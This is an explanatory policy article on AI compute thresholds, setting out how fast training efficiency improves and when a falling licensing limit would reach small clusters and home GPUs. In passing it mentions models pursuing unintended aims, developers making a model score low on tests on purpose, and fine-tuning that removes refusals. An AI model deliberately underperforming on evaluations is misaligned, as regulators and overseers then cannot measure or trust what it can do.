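# Lowering AI licensing thresholds as training becomes more efficient

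## What a compute threshold is and why it goes out of date

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model above which a law or treaty imposes a duty, a licence requirement or a ban. The European Union and California have put such thresholds into law, mainly to decide which developers must give the public and the authorities information about their models. Some researchers and campaigners want stricter rules that would ban training above the threshold or allow it only with a licence. Every fixed threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation.

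*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24, roughly a seventh as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, places DeepSeek-V3 near the state of the art as late as August 2025, so it was unlikely to have been weaker than GPT-4. A threshold of 10^25 operations, set in 2023 to cover models as capable as GPT-4, would have covered GPT-4 but missed DeepSeek-V3. The ratio is rough because OpenAI has never published its own figure, but the result would be the same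 if the true ratio were four or ten.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls to a third every year. A capability that takes 10^25 operations now will take 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. Call the yearly divisor the efficiency factor, g, so that here g = 3. A regulator who wants the line to go on marking the same capability has to divide it by g each year too. Starting from a threshold T₀, the line after t years stands at

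T(t) = T₀ / g^t

and a line that follows this rule is a constant-capability threshold. How large g really is, and whether one number can describe it, is an empirical matter on which estimates differ.

### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an NVIDIA A100, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 A100-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten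 weeks, and longer in practice because chips never run at their full rated speed.

For the large language models at issue here, a simple formula gives a good estimate before anyone switches a chip on:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words in the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

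Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token, so with 14.8 trillion tokens the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, in line with the figure in MIRI's draft.

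There is no agreed standard for counting a model's training compute. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little, because the compute used for the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year and small counting errors are negligible by comparison. This seems right for a rule that only requires developers to report their training runs. The argument seems weaker for a ban, because developers then have an incentive to plan runs that end just under the threshold and to dispute which compute counts toward it.

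### Why regulators use compute at all

Regulators care about harm, and Heim and Koessler describe three links that connect training compute to it indirectly. As training compute increases, loss (the model's error in predicting text) falls along regular curves called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, through misuse or through the model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Because none of these links is tight, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

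Their case for using it anyway is mostly practical. A developer knows N and D when it plans a run, so it can tell a regulator in advance whether the run will exceed the threshold. Afterwards an outsider can check the claim against the chip supplier's records, without seeing the training data or the model's design. Capabilities are harder to establish, because nobody can test a model before it exists, forecasts of what it will be able to do are unreliable, and testers can miss abilities even in a finished model. Knowing compute in advance matters a great deal for a rule meant to act before training begins, such as a licence to train.

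Compute is also harder to game than a capability test. A developer can deliberately make a model score low on a test, but using less compute with a given algorithm produces a worse model. A high compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip rental costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding salaries and failed experiments.

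They conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, and that tests of the model itself should determine what precautions the developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same position. A licensing or prohibition scheme based on compute alone relies on the measure more heavily than either paper recommends, especially if the threshold has to stay accurate for a decade.

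### What happens when a developer crosses the line

Crossing a compute threshold can trigger very different obligations, depending on the proposal. The mildest is a duty to report or disclose. The developer may train and release the model but must notify an authority, test for dangers or publish its safety practices. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a duty of this kind at 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

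A licence or permit is stricter, since the developer has to wait for approval. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill drafted by the Center for AI Policy in 2024, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. In the same year, four US senators, including Mitt Romney, proposed a framework that included licensing before deployment. Neither proposal has become law.

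Some proposals use a compute threshold to ban training, with no option to apply for a license. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested in 2023 that a moratorium on training start at 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's draft treaty sets its prohibition at the same figure.

| Instrument | Line (training FLOP) | Legal effect above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Law presumes "systemic risk"; provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Law since 2024 |
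| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer must publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | Law since 2025 |
| MIRI's draft agreement, monitored line | 10^22 | International inspectors monitor the training run | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft agreement, strict line | 10^24 | Ban on training | Proposal |

Neither law in the table requires a license. A company may begin a training run of 10^27 FLOP in Paris or San Francisco without anyone's permission, but it must provide information, carry out testing and take precautions. Under the European law, it can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it.

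The strictest measure in the table, MIRI's ban, has a lower compute threshold than either law's disclosure duties. Heim and Koessler favour the reverse, with higher thresholds for heavier requirements, because compute is a crude measure that will catch harmless models. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims to stop the advance towards AI far beyond human ability, so it deliberately sets the ban slightly below the compute of models near the 2025 state of the art. Catching many harmless models is justified if one thinks the next few advances could be fatal, but looks very hard to justify otherwise.

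The consequences of moving a threshold also depend on its legal effect. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by mid-2024. Lowering a reporting threshold into that range would require many more developers to file reports and give the regulator many more to review, while lowering a ban into it would forbid training models that people routinely build and use.

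### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Algorithmic efficiency gains and hardware improvements both make AI cheaper to train, but only the efficiency gains make a threshold inaccurate. They come from better designs, training methods or data, and they reduce the number of operations that a capability requires. Hardware improvements reduce the price of each operation but not the number required. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is equally capable whether the chips were cheap or expensive.

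Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4 times a year. If a 10^25 FLOP run starts at their figure of $7 million, cheaper hardware alone brings it down to about $2.6 million after three years. If we again assume g = 3, the capability that once needed 10^25 FLOP then needs only 3.7 × 10^23, which costs a little under $100,000. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would still cover a developer who can afford the larger run, but it would miss one who uses the smaller run to reach the earlier capability.

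Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act treats algorithmic and hardware progress alike, telling the Commission to amend its thresholds in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that including hardware efficiency was a misunderstanding. Cheaper hardware changes how many people can afford to train a model above the threshold, which affects the burden of regulation and the work of enforcing it. But it gives no reason to think that models at the threshold have become more dangerous.

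The efficiency trend does not by itself determine whether a threshold should rise or fall. As algorithms improve, more startups and academics can train capable models, so a threshold that falls to keep up with a given capability will cover more of them each year. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall if its purpose is to track risk. The threshold could fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise if society learns to defend itself against that capability, or if experience shows that models at that level do little harm. Advocates of a ban whose threshold falls steadily are in effect assuming that defences will not improve much, or that no defence would work against the capability in question.

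### Open weights and fine-tuning

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are both open-weight models, which means anyone can download their trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. A company that keeps its parameters on its own servers can withdraw a model or restrict its use, but nobody can recall parameters once copies are in circulation. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open models may warrant a lower threshold for some duties for this reason. MIRI's drafters accept that they cannot stop people from using open models already released. They aim instead to prevent large modifications, with a separate ban on post-training such models with more than 10^23 FLOP.

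Fine-tuning, or post-training, is further training of a model after its first, large training run, which is called pre-training. It can, for instance, make the model better at mathematics or stop it from refusing requests. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, with 14% the highest figure they knew of for a large model. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers, so these shares may be too low for recent models. Though they may use little compute, fine-tuning and other enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in its original training compute would.

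This creates a second problem for thresholds. One per cent of a 10^24 run is 10^22 FLOP, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* equates with about a week's work for 16 H100s, NVIDIA chips rated at roughly 990 trillion operations a second. (The calculation is almost exact at that speed, but a real run would take longer.) A small group could download a free model and, with a modest budget for renting chips, turn it into one well beyond anything it could have trained from scratch. The group could then be far above or far below the threshold, depending on whether the law adds the original developer's compute to the group's own or counts only the new training.

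Compute used after training also affects how capable a model is. A model does better on hard problems when it writes out its reasoning at length, or when it produces many answers and the user keeps the best. Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers could shift compute from training to use and get an equally capable system with less training compute.

### The call for a falling ceiling

The idea of deliberately lowering the threshold reached a wide public in March 2023, through an article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He was responding to a new open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky argued that six months was far too short, because making superhuman AI safe might take decades and a first failure would kill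 everyone. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He would have preferred to exempt systems trained only for biology, but was willing to drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

Yudkowsky wrote in an article that governments should cap the computing power anyone may use in a training run, and then keep lowering the cap "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He wrote that they should also track every graphics processor sold and, as a last resort, be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Most of the argument that followed was about the airstrikes, and a reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. The falling cap got much less attention, though it would affect far more people if it worked as described. Yudkowsky did not say how high the cap should start,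 how fast it should fall or where it should stop.

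## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

How fast a threshold would have to fall depends on the efficiency factor g, and published estimates of g range from about 1.6 to 60. The threshold would have to fall by a little over a third in a year at the lowest estimate and by 98% at the highest. Some of this spread is statistical noise, but a good deal of it arises because researchers use the same name for different measurements. Which measurement matters depends on the threshold's purpose.

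### How researchers measure it

The simplest method starts from a fixed score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. The researcher lists the models that have reached that score, with the release date and training compute of each, and keeps only those that set a new record for low compute. On a logarithmic scale the records step downwards over time, and the slope of a straight line fitted through them gives g. Some researchers report a halving time instead. If the compute needed halves every h months, then

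g = 2^(12/h)

so a halving time of eight months means that g is about 2.8.

Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this method to image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7 per year. They warned that this figure may greatly understate progress, because the measurement starts only once a model has reached the chosen level and so leaves out the work that first made the capability possible.

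The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and models. Suppose model P reaches the chosen score in January 2024 with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, model Q in January 2025 with 2 × 10^24, and model R in January 2026 with 5 × 10^23. The compute has fallen 16-fold in two years, so g = 4. If P's developer never disclosed its compute, and the earliest model with a known figure is a less efficient one from the same month that used 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the fall becomes 64-fold and g = 8. If P's compute is known but R was trained mainly on mathematics and never matches P on a benchmark of general knowledge, then on that benchmark Q is still the model that matches P with the least compute after two years, so the fall is only fourfold and g = 2.

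Real data can give much more extreme results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone implies a g of 5^12, or about 240 million. The example comes from Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), a review by Anson Ho, who also led two of the main studies in the field.

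The alternative is to use all the models at once to fit an equation that links capability, compute and date. This draws on many more models, but if the equation is wrong, the estimate of g will be wrong too.

### The main estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took the second route in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, where the score reflects how well a model predicts the next word. They then fitted scaling laws with an added term for progress over time. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. This estimate is the usual source for the claim that efficiency improves "3× a year". The *International AI Safety Report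 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

The estimate is best read as a record of past progress. It stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, so it misses the reasoning models that developers have since built with reinforcement learning. It is also less certain than its interval suggests. A recalculation on updated data widened the range to between 1.5 and 64. The researcher Parker Whitfill raised a deeper problem. The equation treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date, but some have better algorithms and data. If those laboratories also use more compute, it is hard to tell whether the methods or the compute produced the better model. Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, calls this "potentially quite a devastating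 rebuttal".

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, brought the measurement closer to the present. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum, so they combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C. For models that share a training recipe they assume

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same C falls by a factor of

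g = exp(Δb / k)

They estimate Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which makes g about 6. The result depends almost entirely on k, which they could estimate only from twelve models in three families of Meta's Llama. The first two families give a g of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers could not identify why. Given these uncertainties, they put the range for g at 1 to 50.

The highest of the main estimates comes from MIRI. Aaron Scher, a researcher there, went back to the simple method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. He then fitted a separate line for each level of the index. A selection of his results shows how unsteady the method is:

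| Score reached | Models that set a record | First to last record | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 |
| 40 | 6 | January 2025 to September 2025 | 17 |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025 to September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August 2025 to September 2025 | 2.1 |

The median across all levels is 16. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57, which Scher rounds to 60. The weighted average excludes scores of 50 and above, where at most two models determine the line. He expected 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

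As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold reduction that would come to about 46-fold a year if it continued. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the same tests. Users therefore need more compute to run it, which offsets part of what the developer saved in training.

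Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected to Scher's method in a public exchange. He first argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and again got a median of 16, with a weighted average of 44, and Shah withdrew the point. His other objections were stronger. Results ranging from 2 to 30,000 suggest that the method is unreliable. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which makes newer models look better than they are, and reasoning models shift compute from training to use.

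Scher and Shah disagreed less than their argument suggests. Shah agreed that a g of 3 is too low for the kind of progress Scher was measuring. Both also forecast the least compute that would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2026, one year after its release. The original model was trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a g of 20, and Shah forecast 3 × 10^23, which implies about 13. Shah thinks this kind of target exaggerates real progress.

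### Catching up and pushing ahead

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress. This is the time between someone first reaching a capability with a certain amount of compute and others being able to reach it with less. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is how much further the leading developer can get with the same compute because its methods have improved. It is hard to observe, because that would require knowing how well the old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them at the time.

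There are several reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. Followers know that the goal can be reached, and often roughly how. They can use the leader's model to produce training data for their own. The first developer to arrive may also have used more compute than it needed, which makes the next efficient model look like a bigger improvement in method than it is. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of progress in methods. In principle, progress could instead be faster at the frontier. If extra compute improves capability very little there, a modest improvement in method has the same effect as a large increase in compute.

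In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) draw a similar distinction between two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, can train a better model on the same budget. A constant-capability threshold exists to counter the access effect, so it should follow catch-up progress, which is the fall in the minimum compute needed to reach that capability, whether the saving came from a new algorithm or from copying.

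Catch-up rates seem less clearly relevant to a ban meant to prevent something that does not exist yet, such as MIRI's draft treaty, because there is no system for others to imitate. The treaty's drafters need to know how capable a system better methods could produce from a training run just under the compute limit, which depends on frontier progress. The catch-up figures of 16 to 60 probably overstate the danger from such runs. However, Hernandez and Brown suspected that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterward. If so, none of the measured rates would be a safe guide.

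### Whether small models gain as much as large ones

The estimates so far treat g as the same for models of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Together, the innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, raised the total to a factor of about 76, or only 1.5 a year over the eleven years.

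Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the models. Around 2017 the field began to move from LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute at 10^15 FLOP and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. If that trend is extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text contributes another factor of 3.7. With the smaller innovations added, the total reduction is a factor of about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The researchers conclude that developers with large budgets gained far more from new algorithms than those with small budgets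 did.

Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The finding about small models needs no such extrapolation, and other evidence supports it. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each period between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. The compute needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy tests fell by a factor of 1.57 a year (range 1.49 to 1.65). Better data reduced the compute needed much more than better recipes did, twelvefold over the period against 3.7-fold. They left out post-training and text generated by other models, and they think some of the recipes would have helped only in larger runs.

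Another check is how much easier it has become to match GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, algorithmic progress made training a model to GPT-2's level of error 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times faster each year. But training also gets faster when programmers keep the chips busier, which does not change the FLOP count. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives what it describes as a rough breakdown of a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from optimised software, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7 a year.

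For small models trained from scratch, the evidence points to a g between 1.5 and 2. It is less certain that efficiency is still improving faster for large models than for small ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests whether scores have risen more or less strongly with compute since late 2022. The estimates all point towards larger gains at larger scale, but none is statistically significant. This does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the move to transformers was over by 2022.

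The historical rate includes the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, which cannot lower a threshold set in 2025 because that threshold already reflects what transformers could do. Gundlach and colleagues found that a series of ever larger transformers of one design appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with a slightly simpler transformer. If architecture were the only source of gains, lowering a threshold set now by a factor of 3 each year would be too fast. However, the higher rates measured since 2023 suggest that better data and post-training have more than made up the difference. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the move to reasoning models alone reduced the pre-training compute needed tenfold, though these models cost more to run.

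### What small models inherit from large ones

A hobbyist rarely has to train a model from scratch. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of its teacher's training compute. That is roughly a 33-fold reduction in one step, equal to about eight years of progress at the rate Patel and Han found.

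The practice has since spread to training data in general. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Much of the apparent efficiency gain between such models may come from this difference in data.

Distillation undermines the inference that hobbyists gain little. It also complicates the accounting, because the usual estimates count the student model's training compute but not the teacher's. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason. Scher included them, arguing that existing models will be available to help train new ones. His choice seems right for a threshold that counts only the new training run. The choice may also matter less than expected, since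 Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models, and developers often do not say whether a model is distilled.

The price of using AI gives some idea of how much small models gain from the best ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the cost of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions from open-weight models falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The paper treats the match with the 2024 estimate for training as a sign that both are sound. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes this and attributes the fall in prices mainly to distillation, which transfers improvements in the best models to small ones. If that is right, small models have been improving by a factor of roughly 3 a year, about twice as fast as they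 would on their own, but only because the best models kept improving.

A strict ban on training larger models would cut off the supply of better teachers. A student can approach its teacher's level with little compute, but distillation alone will not take it far beyond. The compute saved by distillation should therefore shrink as the best students close in on the best existing teacher. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress as well, since some improvements show their value only in large runs. Both effects would probably make g lower under an effective ban than it is now. No one knows how much lower, because all the data come from years in which the largest models grew rapidly.

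### A range for the arithmetic

The researchers who have studied the evidence most closely give wide ranges that overlap considerably. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho puts g at about 10 once post-training is included, more than three times his 2024 estimate. His 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, and he says the number might change from day to day. Scher's central figure is 20. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3 to 60.

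A 60-fold fall each year may describe a year or two of catching up, but that rate cannot plausibly hold for long. After five years, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.3 × 10^16, the scale of the toy models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The low estimate, a 1.6-fold fall each year, applies to someone who trains a small model without help from larger ones, and few people will do that while good open-weight models are free to download.

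Reasonable values for a threshold that follows catch-up progress are therefore 3 (slow), 10 (central) and 20 (fast). The slow case deserves more weight over longer periods and under stricter bans. Progress could also speed up, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces these gains. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, very roughly, that this feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself but has been getting stronger.

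## How long a falling limit would take to reach small models

The rule for a constant-capability threshold, T(t) = T₀ / g^t, gives the height of the line after t years. It can also be turned round to show when the line will come down to a training run of a particular size. Call that size L, set T(t) equal to it and solve for t:

T₀ / g^t = L

g^t = T₀ / L

t = ln(T₀ / L) / ln(g)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. The limit takes the same time to fall tenfold whatever its starting level. That time is 2.1 years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and about seven months if g is 60.

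The formula assumes that g is the same every year and for runs of every size. It also assumes that regulators know which capability is dangerous and have set T₀ correctly to mark it, and that the law sets no minimum for the threshold. All of these assumptions are doubtful, so the results below show what the rule implies arithmetically and are not forecasts.

### A small cluster and a home computer

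One useful reference point is 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft treaty. 16 H100s could do that much computation in about a week. MIRI chose this threshold partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident.

The other is what one person can do with a single consumer graphics card, the kind sold for video games. Suppose the card is a fifth as fast as an H100, so that it performs about 2 × 10^14 operations a second. If it ran without a break for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, it would perform about 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

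The landmark is close to what a hobbyist with good software can already achieve, even though real training runs fall short of a chip's rated speed. The software described in *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on one NVIDIA RTX 4090 at 4,300 tokens a second, 61% of the theoretical maximum. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 1.8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 4.7 × 10^20 in 30 days. The software does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the card handles faster than 16-bit ones.

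At g = 3, a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's ban would, takes ln(2,000) / ln(3) = 6.9 years to fall to the home computer's 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 2,000 times smaller. A limit that starts at 10^26 FLOP has to fall by a factor of 200,000, which takes 11.1 years. The table gives the years for other values of g.

| g | 10^24 to 10^22 | 10^24 to 5 × 10^20 | 10^26 to 10^22 | 10^26 to 5 × 10^20 |
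|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The slow, central and fast cases for catch-up progress use values of 3, 10 and 20. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses about 6, while Scher's median is 16 and weighted average is 60. At the central value, a limit of 10^24 that started to fall today would reach a home computer in a little over three years.

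Errors in the landmark change these times fairly little. If the 16 H100s ran at 40% of their rated speed, they would need about two and a half weeks to perform 10^22 operations. In one week they would perform only 4 × 10^21, and the limit would take another ten months to fall that far at g = 3, or five months at g = 10. If a hobbyist bought a second card, or ran the first for two months, the limit would reach them about four months sooner at g = 10.

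The starting level matters much more, and proposals differ widely on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the four that name a level for a ban put it between 10^24 and 10^27. A limit starting at 10^27 would take 6.3 years to reach a home computer at g = 10. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also reports a threshold of 10^21 in the treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil, whose moratorium would start at 10^24. A single RTX 4090 running the software just described could pass 10^21 in about nine weeks, even if the limit had not fallen at all.

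The table also treats the home computer as fixed, although cards get faster. If the landmark grows by a factor h each year, the two meet after

t = ln(T₀ / L₀) / ln(g × h)

where L₀ is the landmark today. If consumer cards improve about 1.4 times a year, as machine learning chips have for a given price, a line starting at 10^24 meets the home computer after 5.3 years instead of 6.9 at g = 3, and after 2.9 instead of 3.3 at g = 10. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, give an example of the two trends working together. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

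### Running a model at home is much easier than training one

People with ordinary computers can already download a capable model. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card trailed the best models of any kind. It calculated the largest model a card's memory could hold with each parameter compressed to about four bits, which was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. It then fitted trend lines to the scores of the best small models and of the best models overall, and measured the average distance between the two trends.

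| Measure | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 |

The lag in everyday use may be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, and the lag is longest on the one measure based on users' judgements. The estimate also allows for only about 8,000 tokens at a time, while reasoning models can average 20,000 in a single answer and need more memory for it. However, people who accept slow answers can run larger models by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory.

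Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, can run on one of these cards but could not be trained on one. It scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-mini had scored seven months earlier. It uses about 3 billion parameters to produce each token, which takes about 6 billion operations, and the card can do those in a tiny fraction of a second. Training the model took about 7.8 × 10^23 operations. One RTX 4090 would need almost 140 years to do that many at the speed Schultheis and Alistarh measured. The model also would not fit on the card during training, which takes much more memory than running. Schultheis and Alistarh needed about 54 gigabytes to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which takes up less than 4 gigabytes when compressed for use.

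A falling limit on training compute would therefore reach two groups of small-model developers at very different times. Hobbyists who train from scratch at home would stay under it for years on most of the assumptions above, while companies that train models for people to run at home would meet it almost at once. A limit that started at 10^24 would fall below the compute used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B after about three months at g = 3, and after less than six weeks at g = 10. Training the same model with the same methods would then be illegal, but a company could still lawfully train an equally capable one using newer methods that need less compute.

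Larger open-weight models, which need more than one consumer card, are closer to the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its index of overall capability. That gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025. The lag varies with the skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, and estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking and other cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for that model's successor, GLM-5.3.

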